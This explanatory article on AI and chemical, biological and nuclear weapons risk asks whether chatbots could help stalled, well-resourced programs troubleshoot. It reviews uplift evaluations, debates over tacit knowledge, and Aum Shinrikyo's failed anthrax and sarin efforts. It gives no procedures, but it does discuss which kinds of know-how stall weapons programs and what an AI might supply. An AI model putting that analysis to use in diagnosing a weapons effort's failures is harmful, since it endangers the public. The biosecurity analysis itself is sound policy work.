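# AI as a troubleshooting aid for competent but struggling weapons programs

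## What is the claim about AI and struggling weapons programs?

Since 2023, governments, researchers and AI companies have been asking whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of it also focuses on people with little training, and on whether a chatbot could help them make a weapon they could not otherwise have made.

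A different claim, which has gained support more recently, is that the larger danger lies with states and armed groups that already have money, premises and trained staff, but whose work keeps failing. These groups already know the basics and need help with troubleshooting, which means working out why a technical process failed and what to change. If AI is good at this, it might be more useful to a stalled program than to a beginner.

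Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with AI than with the other resources they have. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe it as doing complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. Trials with beginners usually compare AI with an internet search. A weapons program also has other resources, including its own scientists and its records of earlier attempts, so AI gives it uplift only to the extent that it improves on all of these.

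### Three kinds of actor

A novice is a person with little or no training or practice in the relevant field, but few of the documents covered here describe someone who knows nothing. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of dangerous users that twelve AI developers had published. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) also assumes some, but minimal, technical training.

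A struggling program is a weapons effort by a state or group that has money, facilities and trained people but is stalled or failing. An advanced state has world-class specialists and a long record of success in such work, and needs little help from a chatbot.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) divides the possible makers of biological weapons into five tiers, which map roughly onto the three kinds as follows.

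| Tier in Righetti | People and facilities | Budget | Nearest kind here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5 people, no more than an undergraduate degree, basic home set-up | $10,000–$1 million | Novice |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5 people with relevant PhDs, perhaps with access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million | None of the three |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs, moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million–$100 million | Struggling program |
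| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs, purpose-built facilities, plausibly state-linked | $10 million–$1 billion | Struggling program |
| Highly capable group | World-class team, state-of-the-art facilities, likely state-linked | $100 million–$10 billion | Advanced state |

Righetti cites figures for what past weapons programs spent. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. Estimates for state biological weapons programs range from $30 million for South Africa to $35 billion for the Soviet Union, with Iraq at $80 million.

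*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines the middle of the range differently, as "moderately capable groups" with hundreds of researchers who work at PhD but not world-class level, in good but not state-of-the-art facilities.

All these tiers measure resources rather than results, so a well-resourced program can still be struggling, at least for a while or in one part of its work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that even the American and Soviet biological programs at times met problems they could not overcome.

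### Why the early work was about novices

The focus on novices goes back to the first safety tests. OpenAI published a safety document for GPT-4 in spring 2023. According to a passage quoted in *El desinterés y la exageración confunden los riesgos reales*, an article on AI and biological weapons, the company expected the model's information to be most useful to individuals and non-state actors without formal scientific training. A few weeks later, news emerged of a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Chan and colleagues recount that it showed chatbots could, within an hour, name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest how to acquire them. The same year, a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

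AI companies then built the question into their safety policies, which set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain CBRN weapons. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers and also asked how well the tests showed whether AI could help amateurs. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes the debate as mainly about scientific novices.

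There were sound reasons for this. Righetti chose to study lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. Righetti adds that the effect of AI on state programs needs separate study. Novices are also easier to run trials with. They differ from one another far less than trained people do, so researchers can randomly split a few dozen of them into groups with and without AI and expect the groups to be comparable.

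The habit continues in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for a new AI model. The report describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. It concludes that neither model gave novices material help. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the report states that the trial does not capture laboratory skill or troubleshooting, which are the abilities that matter most for the claim about struggling programs.

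### The case for looking at trained people first

The idea that AI might rescue a failing weapons program appeared early in the debate. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, suggested that language models might remove some of the barriers that past biological weapons efforts had met, in part by helping with troubleshooting. Trained scientists led the efforts in the historical examples, but Sandbrink still placed language models mainly under "lowering barriers", which means giving more people access to existing abilities. The other category, "raising the ceiling", covered specialised biological design tools, which might let skilled groups do things nobody had done before.

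Some authors now use "raising the ceiling" for any uplift to people who are already trained. A struggling program fits neither heading well, because its staff are not beginners but are usually trying to do something that others managed decades ago. The wording of company policies can leave a similar gap. The Anthropic policies that Zhang quotes place people with basic technical backgrounds under the general heading for CBRN weapons and "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" under a heading for novel ones, so an expert team that is failing to make a known weapon has no obvious place.

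Critics of the focus on novices made their fullest argument for giving priority to trained people in March 2026, in response to a randomised laboratory trial with 153 participants. In the trial, access to AI had not significantly improved novices' completion of the tasks. The critics replied that the trial had measured the wrong thing, or at least not the most important thing.

They argue that when a model becomes better at biology, the first people to benefit are those who know what to ask, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and can recognise a successful result. Novices have to wait until the model is good enough to make up for their lack of these skills, and by then trained users will have been using the model's abilities for much longer. Expert uplift is therefore an earlier signal than novice uplift.

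If that is right, evidence that AI gives novices little help would not show that the risk is low. Under a safety policy that waits for evidence about novices, a developer could keep releasing more capable models until a novice demonstrably succeeded, and by then trained users might have had years of help.

The critics also cite two historical cases. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and the person who posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001 was probably a senior biodefence researcher. They conclude that the people to worry about most have some expertise but lack something particular, such as a piece of knowledge, access to equipment or a way past one difficult step. Aum supports this conclusion better than the anthrax case does, because Aum's program was struggling, while the 2001 attacker, if investigators identified the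 right person, already had the necessary skills and workplace.

Because experts differ from one another, the critics propose measuring expert uplift by comparing each expert's performance on matched tasks with and without AI. The most direct objection to their position is that novices far outnumber experts, so even a small chance of success for each novice might add up to a greater total risk than experts pose.

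The March 2026 argument was about individuals and small groups working in biology. The claim about struggling programs is broader, covering states, large organisations and all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Companies have begun to consider such actors. In February 2026, as Zhang reports, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

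### What kind of help might a program get?

An early attempt to list the possibilities came from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, set out five ways in which a language model might contribute to making CBRN weapons. It might:

- help a user think through a production process and what it requires
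- give technical assistance when something goes wrong
- write computer code for simulating or evaluating designs
- help to design parts
- send designs to a manufacturing service.

Stewart thought that using a model to think through a process would add little, because the information was probably already in books and on the web, and that stopping models from providing it would be disproportionate in most cases. Simulation code looked to Stewart like one of the areas where models were most likely to be of real help. Models in early 2024 could not yet produce working engineering designs, let alone have them made.

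Technical assistance is the item on the list closest to troubleshooting, because it is the only one that assumes the user has already tried and failed. Stewart imagined a user who describes a problem, or uploads records or pictures of it, and asks the model for a diagnosis. Governments control the export of technical assistance for weapons and for dual-use technologies (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), so a model that gave such help to foreign nationals might breach export rules.

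For any of the five, Stewart wanted evaluators to ask whether the model played a new role or merely repackaged what a user could find online. This included whether a model can hold and pass on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice or shared work and find hard or impossible to write down. In 2024 Stewart considered the question about tacit knowledge unresolved.

### Five parts of the claim

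The claim combines several statements that could be true or false separately. Evidence can test each of them.

1. Struggling programs fail largely for want of know-how. They might instead fail because of bad management, missing materials, outside pressure or a loss of political interest, and technical advice would do little about any of those. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses integration, the work of making the separate stages and parts of a program fit together, and argues that the secrecy of covert programs gets in the way of learning.

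2. AI can supply the kind of know-how that is missing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts to diagnose problems, but holds that they would still need hands-on experiments, and that written advice cannot replace tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue the reverse: that safety assessments have relied too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

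3. AI helps these programs more than it helps novices. The answer may depend on how one counts. Chan and colleagues suggest that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms, because they start from a higher level, while even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and a program's from 20% to 30%. The novice's chance would have grown tenfold and the program's only by half. Yet the program would have gained ten percentage points, and the novice less than one.

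4. Struggling programs can and do use AI in this way. A secret program has reason to hesitate before describing its difficulties to a foreign company's chatbot, which may refuse to help and whose owner may be watching for misuse. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight, change that calculation.

5. The added danger from these programs exceeds the added danger from novices. This depends on how many actors of each kind exist and how many of them want to cause mass harm, as well as on what AI does for them. It also depends on how hard the task is. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, finds that a powerful actor is the likelier source of an attack when the attack takes many steps, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake as the number of steps falls.

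AI troubleshooting makes struggling programs more dangerous only if they lack know-how that AI can supply and actually turn to AI for it. Whether they are a greater worry than novices is a separate question. A program could gain proportionally less than a novice and still become the greater danger, because it starts much closer to a working weapon. Even if novices were the greater worry, struggling programs could remain a serious risk that tests on novices would miss.

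## What is tacit knowledge, and can it be put into words?

AI can rescue a stalled weapons program only if the know-how it lacks can be conveyed in words or pictures. People disagree about how much of it can be, partly because they use "tacit knowledge" to mean different things. The idea is much older than the debate about AI and began in an argument about whether governments should plan science.

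### Polanyi's idea

Michael Polanyi was an émigré chemist working in Britain in the mid-twentieth century. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article for the CIA's journal, recounts that Polanyi feared for the freedom of science under Hitler and Stalin, and also in Britain, where some scientists wanted the state to direct research. He argued that research depends on knowledge so personal that no state could ever possess it, and that only working scientists could therefore manage science. His underlying observation that "we can know more than we can tell" has outlasted that political dispute.

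Dennis gives an example from the 1930s. Physicists at Berkeley had invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, and published many papers about it. Other laboratories still often failed to build one without help from a Berkeley student. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the time, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on by impersonal means such as documents. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into words or symbols. The words in brackets matter because a telephone call may be enough to get knowledge that nobody has written down yet, but neither a call nor a chatbot will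 help with knowledge that nobody can write down.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins reached the same idea independently and had not heard of Polanyi until a referee pointed out the connection. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first made one work in 1968 and announced it in 1970.

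In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. To check for others, Collins sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searched grant applications and citations. Collins later interviewed staff at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. The laser suited the study because success was easy to recognise. It was also cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

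Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was considerable by then. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a member of staff who moved between them.

Some of the gap was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proves the work was done but never includes enough information for anyone to repeat it. British laboratories competed with one another, and some answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more.

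In other cases, the people with working lasers did not know what made them work. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a heavy component that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put on the bench. Its wire would then be too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen the component held up close to the electrode on a metal frame, and would have copied the frame, perhaps without knowing what it was for.

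The missing knowledge could also be that a detail did not matter. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

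Another British group, not among the seven, built what its members thought was an exact copy of a working laser. The copy did not work, they could not explain why, and they gave up. They were in a similar position to a struggling weapons program.

Collins's evidence was narrow, covering seven laboratories and one new device, and he did not claim that nobody could ever build the laser from publications. By the time the study appeared, an unusually thorough article had come out, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Staff at an American university were trying to follow it, and they began by telephoning its authors.

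Such delays can be much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reports that Western scientists did not successfully repeat a set of Russian measurements on sapphire until 1999, about 20 years after the originals. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to know-how that had not reached the Western scientists.

### Knowledge that could be told, and knowledge that could not

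Collins later decided that these studies had mixed several things together. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, a book published in 2010, separated them:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do but its owner cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by living or working among its members.

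Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, that relational knowledge stays tacit for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to know. Collins now thinks that much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. It would have felt no different to them from other kinds of tacit knowledge, because they still had to meet someone who had it.

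Collins holds that people could in principle make somatic knowledge explicit too, but reading an explanation of a skill does not give someone the skill. A physicist can write out how a bicycle stays upright, but a child who reads the explanation still won't be able to ride one.

Collins thinks collective knowledge is the only kind that nobody can make explicit, at least "as far as we can foresee". A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, for example, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on what the people around the baker expect of bread.

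Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, disputes that such knowledge belongs to a group, arguing that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by dealing with one another. If Turner is right, what looks like a community's knowledge is many individual habits, and there may be no kind of know-how that is impossible in principle to explain. A newcomer would still have to spend time with the people who have the know-how.

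### Could nuclear weapons be "uninvented"?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on know-how that exists only in people. If design work stopped, and the designers retired or died without training successors, that know-how would be lost. Nuclear weapons would then be uninvented in a qualified sense, because a state that wanted them back would have to go through something like the original invention again.

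They drew on the history of nuclear weapons and on interviews with American designers. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they write that Manhattan Project physicists expected design to be the easy part. One future Nobel laureate advised a colleague not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

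The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American test device in June 1945. Copying it took the Soviets four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, although several British scientists had worked on it. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that designers at the two American weapons laboratories were emphatic that computer simulation had not removed the need for human judgement. They put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen. According to Dennis, turning an excellent astrophysicist into one took roughly ten years.

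Dennis adds a case that did not involve secrecy between countries. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. This is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it looks, because the Livermore staff were trying designs quite different from those of Los Alamos, and new designs fail for many reasons.

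The Soviet case has a similar difficulty. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so nobody can say how much of the four years went on recreating skills and how much on building an industry. They also concede that people prepared to take shortcuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly, and that South Africa did this to some extent.

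An American experiment of the 1960s also counts against the strong form of their argument. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons and asked them to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but only on paper, so the experiment didn't test how much know-how building the weapon would have taken. It does suggest that design, on which MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument mainly rests, depends less on contact with experienced designers than they thought, at least for a first weapon.

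Dennis argues more generally against treating any skill as permanently tacit. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on the one technician who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, so staff now need only learn to operate it. What counts as tacit therefore changes as equipment improves. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" for nuclear programs, because it makes them fail more often early on, cost more and take longer but does not stop them.

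*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) keeps the idea of uninvention but gives know-how a smaller part in it. Lasting disarmament would also require dismantling the institutions and supply of materials behind the weapons, and changing what people think the weapons are for.

If Dennis is right that missing know-how mainly slows a program down, AI could make a difference to a struggling program by shortening the trial and error, even if it did not supply all of the missing know-how.

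### Biological weapons and where know-how is kept

For many years, the usual view was that biological weapons were becoming easier to make, because organisms occur in nature and methods keep getting simpler. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley were among the scholars who challenged this view. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, credits Vogel with identifying the need for tacit knowledge. In *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, Revill and Jefferson (2014) found that people who discussed biological weapons programs often left tacit knowledge out, understood it poorly and defined it in different ways.

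Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from interviews with scientists, technicians, managers and administrators who had worked in the American and Soviet programs. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes tacit knowledge as what people learn at the bench from what they see and sense. A biologist may say that cells look happy but be unable to explain what a happy cell looks like. People often do not know they have such knowledge. Several veterans first told her that a terrorist group could easily make a biological weapon. When she asked them to go through the work stage by stage, they kept remembering other things the group would need to know, and changed their minds.

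She also reports how long the learning took. Vector, a Soviet institute set up in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists, who needed about five years to learn weapons work even with training from experienced weapons scientists. American veterans, whose program had started from nothing, said they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. These are recollections from large programs with military requirements, and a group with lower standards might be satisfied sooner.

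*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) describes three "reservoirs" of tacit knowledge. Personal knowledge belongs to an individual and comes from years of practice. Some of it is unconscious, and it passes to someone else only through long work side by side. Communal knowledge belongs to a team. No single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisational knowledge is in an institution's habits and ways of reasoning, and in how well it arranges work for people to learn from one another.

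Her main example is the Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which was ordered to produce a weapon that an institute in Russia had designed. The plant received extensive documents and samples, but production took five years. Staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of scientists came from Russia to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments, and the result differed from the original.

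Stepnogorsk is good evidence that documents were not enough for a well-funded state plant. It is less clear what kind of knowledge the visitors brought. Much of it may have been relational knowledge, in Collins's sense, which the documents could have included if their writers had known that colleagues would need it. The three years of adaptation were different. Nobody in Russia or Kazakhstan yet knew how to make the process work at the new site, so there was no know-how to hand over, and the staff had to troubleshoot by experiment.

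Secrecy slows this learning further because it restricts who may talk to whom, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons*. The British laser builders lost months because they were cautious with their rivals, and a covert program may have to be as cautious with its own staff.

### The case that the barrier is overstated

Brent and McKelvey reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In the June 2025 version of their paper, they reject the assumption that biological weapons require tacit knowledge at all, and they give their reasons in the version that RAND, an American research institute, published that December. They examined a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive, and past efforts to document the steps of difficult virology work. From these they listed what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that a language model can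 put each item into words. They then talked with three models from 2024 and found that they gave accurate guidance on a test task in virology.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without a teacher, but it involved one person and a conventional explosive, so it has little bearing on work that depends on many people and stages. The conversations show that models can describe a task correctly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that a correct description is explicit knowledge, and that the Stepnogorsk staff already had plenty of that. Still, the conversations are evidence against the assumption that the useful details are missing from anything a model could have read.

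The biosecurity organisation SecureBio went further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026). Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which are easy to acquire. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and each year thousands of students, some still at school, enter an international competition in engineering organisms.

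Jia and colleagues mainly argue that tacit knowledge is a range of skills, some far harder to acquire than others. Manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to recognise common failures takes weeks or months. Learning to adapt a method to different equipment or local conditions takes months or years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices.

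Pipetting small volumes of liquid is the most routine task in biology, but it can sound hard or easy depending on what a writer emphasizes. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, which treats bench skill as a serious obstacle, notes that students may need more than 50 attempts to pipette correctly. Jia and colleagues list pipetting among the skills that people learn in days. Both can be true, since a student can make that many attempts within days. A reader with laboratory experience replied to Olvera that most such work needs only ordinary coordination.

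The argument that the barrier is a myth therefore has limited force for struggling programs, whose staff learned the easier know-how long ago. If a lack of know-how is holding them back, it is likely the kind that Jia and colleagues place at the hard end of the range: adapting a method to a new site, as at Stepnogorsk, and working out why something has failed when no document explains it.

### Where the sides mean different things

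Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes analysts for avoiding the problem by reducing tacit knowledge to laboratory tips that could be written down. Jia and colleagues criticize the other side for treating basic handling skills and rare expert judgement as one large barrier. Both criticisms are partly right. The table shows approximately how their terms correspond to Collins's.

| The know-how | Collins | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Jia and colleagues |
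|---|---|---|---|
| Could be told, but nobody has told it | Relational | Tacit knowledge that colleagues can make explicit by working and talking together | Weak |
| Skill of hand and eye | Somatic | Personal | Somatic |
| Shared by a group | Collective: the standards and judgement of a community | Communal: what a project team knows between its members | Communal: shared practices, some of which may also be weak or somatic |
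| How an institution works | No separate term | Organisational | No separate term |

The largest difference, in the third row, is over what a team knows. Jia and colleagues think much of it could in principle be written down or practised by individuals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees it as more than the sum of what the members know, a view that is close to Collins's and open to Turner's objection.

The two sides are also discussing different tasks. SecureBio's article is about a person with no laboratory experience taking the simplest route, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is writing about whole programs, which must carry their work through many stages. A beginner might learn enough to take the simplest route even though a state could still fail to complete a whole program.

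Philosophers also use the term in another sense, which can cause confusion in discussions of AI. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, meaning rules that nobody explicitly programmed but that shape what the model does. Whether they do is a separate question from whether they can pass a technician's skill to another person.

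### What could an AI convey?

An AI that reads text and images could in principle convey most relational knowledge, provided that someone has recorded it or that it follows from what people have recorded. It might even do this better than a document, because it could point out problems the user has not thought to ask about. The laser builders did not know which questions to ask, but a model given a photograph of the failed laser might point out the long wire, since the explanation has been in print for decades. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports a 2025 test in which several models outperformed most human virologists at troubleshooting practical laboratory problems. Deliberate secrets are harder to convey because a model cannot repeat what it has never read, although it may be able to work some of it out. Even before chatbots, Revill and Jefferson thought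 that information technology had partly worn away some aspects of tacit knowledge.

A model can convey only part of somatic knowledge. It can describe a technique, look at a picture of the result and suggest what went wrong, which may mean fewer failed attempts, but the person still has to practise. Automation can replace some of the skill, as it did with PCR. Olvera reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected laboratory robots to make such expertise transferable eventually, though today's automated systems need experts to set them up for each new task. A program that already employs skilled technicians has less to gain from this kind of help than a novice does.

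How much collective knowledge, in Collins's sense, can be conveyed in text depends on how much of a community's life is written down. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that "language contains practice", meaning that someone who talks with a group of experts for long enough can learn to talk as they do without doing their work. Language models partly acquire this ability by learning from text. Collins suggests that they might acquire more of it if they could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

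They would still have missed the conversations that nobody recorded. Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that scientists settle new questions largely by talking within closed groups. In one example, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard way of detecting the waves. They declined to pursue it for reasons such as never having heard of the author or the journal, and little in the paper itself would have warned an outsider. A secret weapons program is an extreme case of a closed group, so a model is unlikely to have learned what the program's members know.

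Collins and Thorne make an exception for molecular biology, where they see so much agreement on methods that research amounts to solving set puzzles. They think machines could contribute to this work. If they are right, a model may be missing less of the collective knowledge in that field than in most others. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who stresses how unpredictable living organisms are, would expect the puzzles to be less orderly in practice.

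An AI could not give a program the communal and organisational knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes, because a team or institution has to develop it through its own work. It could explain how successful laboratories share results and learn from failure, but the program's leaders would have to let their staff work that way, and secrecy gives them a reason not to. It also could not tell the staff how to make a process work at a new site, because nobody would know until they had tried, but it could help them interpret each failed attempt and choose what to try next.

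## Why did Aum Shinrikyo's weapons fall so far short of its plans?

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, tried to make biological and chemical weapons between 1990 and 1995. As far as anyone knows, its biological weapons harmed nobody. Its nerve agent killed 20 people in two attacks, far fewer than its leaders intended. The group's history helps test whether technical advice can rescue a struggling program.

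Early accounts of that history were unreliable. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, described writing about the biological work as a case of misinformation repeated from one author to the next. The fullest account came later from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, relied on interviews and letters from former members. They corrected parts of the account in a second edition (2012), which also appeared in Japanese as *オウム真理教*.

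The team held 25 interviews with six former members between 2008 and 2012. Some were on death row, where the team could see them for an hour at most and could not record the conversations. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, did not take part, so the account of that work depends on colleagues who saw only some of it, many years earlier.

### A rich sect with graduate scientists

Shoko Asahara opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and gradually turned it into a religion that expected the end of the world. It had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. Members who took vows as monks or nuns gave it everything they owned. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* cites a US Senate estimate of more than $1 billion for the group's resources in 1995, although other estimates start at $300 million.

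Aum was violent before it had any unusual weapons. In 1989 its members killed a follower who wanted to leave, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 other members stood for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and every candidate lost, with Asahara receiving 1,783 votes. Asahara then ordered his deputies to start work on a biological weapon.

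Danzig and colleagues describe six senior members at the core of the scientific leadership. They were well educated, but none had worked on weapons before joining. Endo had studied at an agricultural university and then researched viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University. Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor who had practised for about a year, and Hideo Murai was a physics graduate who had done research at a steel company. The other two had trained in telecommunications and agricultural engineering.

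The table lists Aum's best-known attacks.

| Date | Weapon | Target | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Biological | Two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and a rival religious group | Nobody harmed |
| June–July 1993 | Biological | Kameido, a district of Tokyo | Complaints of smell and nausea, but no known infections |
| November and December 1993 | Chemical | The leader of a rival religious group | Both attempts failed |
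| 27 June 1994 | Chemical | A residential area of the city of Matsumoto | 7 dead, more than 500 hurt |
| March 1995 | Biological | A Tokyo subway station | Nobody harmed |
| 20 March 1995 | Chemical | The Tokyo subway | 13 dead, between about 1,000 and 6,000 hurt |

Sources disagree on some of these details. The dates for the 1993 attempts come from Nakagawa, but Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* dates an attack on the same man to March 1994 and reports that the spraying equipment broke down and contaminated its operators. The highest figure for subway injuries counts everyone treated in hospital. Later deaths have raised the death tolls to eight in Matsumoto and 14 in Tokyo.

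### The biological effort

In 1990 Aum members drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying what they hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. Asahara had called his followers to a seminar on a distant southern island, where he said they would be safe from a coming disaster. About 1,000 people attended. Nobody in Tokyo fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attack.

That autumn, police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The group expected a raid to follow and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. It returned to biological weapons in 1992, this time working mainly on anthrax.

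*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) provides the best independent evidence about this second effort. On 29 June 1993, five people living near Aum's eight-storey headquarters in Kameido complained of a foul smell. Aum refused to let officials inspect the building. On 1 July neighbours saw mist coming from the roof, and the local environmental office received 118 complaints. Officials collected and refrigerated some of the fluid that had run down the walls. The next day Asahara agreed to stop and to leave the building.

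Nobody looked for anthrax, because nobody suspected Aum of working on it. The public learned what the mist had been only in May 1996, when Asahara appeared in court. In 1999 the local authorities let scientists test the one remaining sample, which contained a harmless strain of anthrax that Japanese vets used to vaccinate livestock. The researchers also telephoned doctors at 39 medical facilities serving about 7,000 people in the area, and none recalled a possible anthrax case. Doctors might have forgotten a mild illness after six years, but the laboratory result makes it unlikely that they missed anything serious.

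Takahashi and colleagues attributed the failure to the harmless bacteria, a preparation that was too weak and spraying equipment that worked badly. They thought the weather may also have contributed.

Aum sprayed more material from a truck in Tokyo later in 1993, again without harming anyone. It made its last biological attempt in March 1995. According to a blogger's 2021 notes on a 2001 article about the program, the member responsible for carrying out that attack sabotaged it, and the leaders then turned to sarin, a nerve agent.

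### The chemical effort

Tsuchiya made sarin in a laboratory, and Asahara wanted it in enormous quantities. About 100 members helped build and run a plant designed to produce 70 tonnes. In their first edition, Danzig and colleagues thought the plant had made a small amount, but in the second they concluded that it had never produced any and that all of Aum's sarin came from laboratory work.

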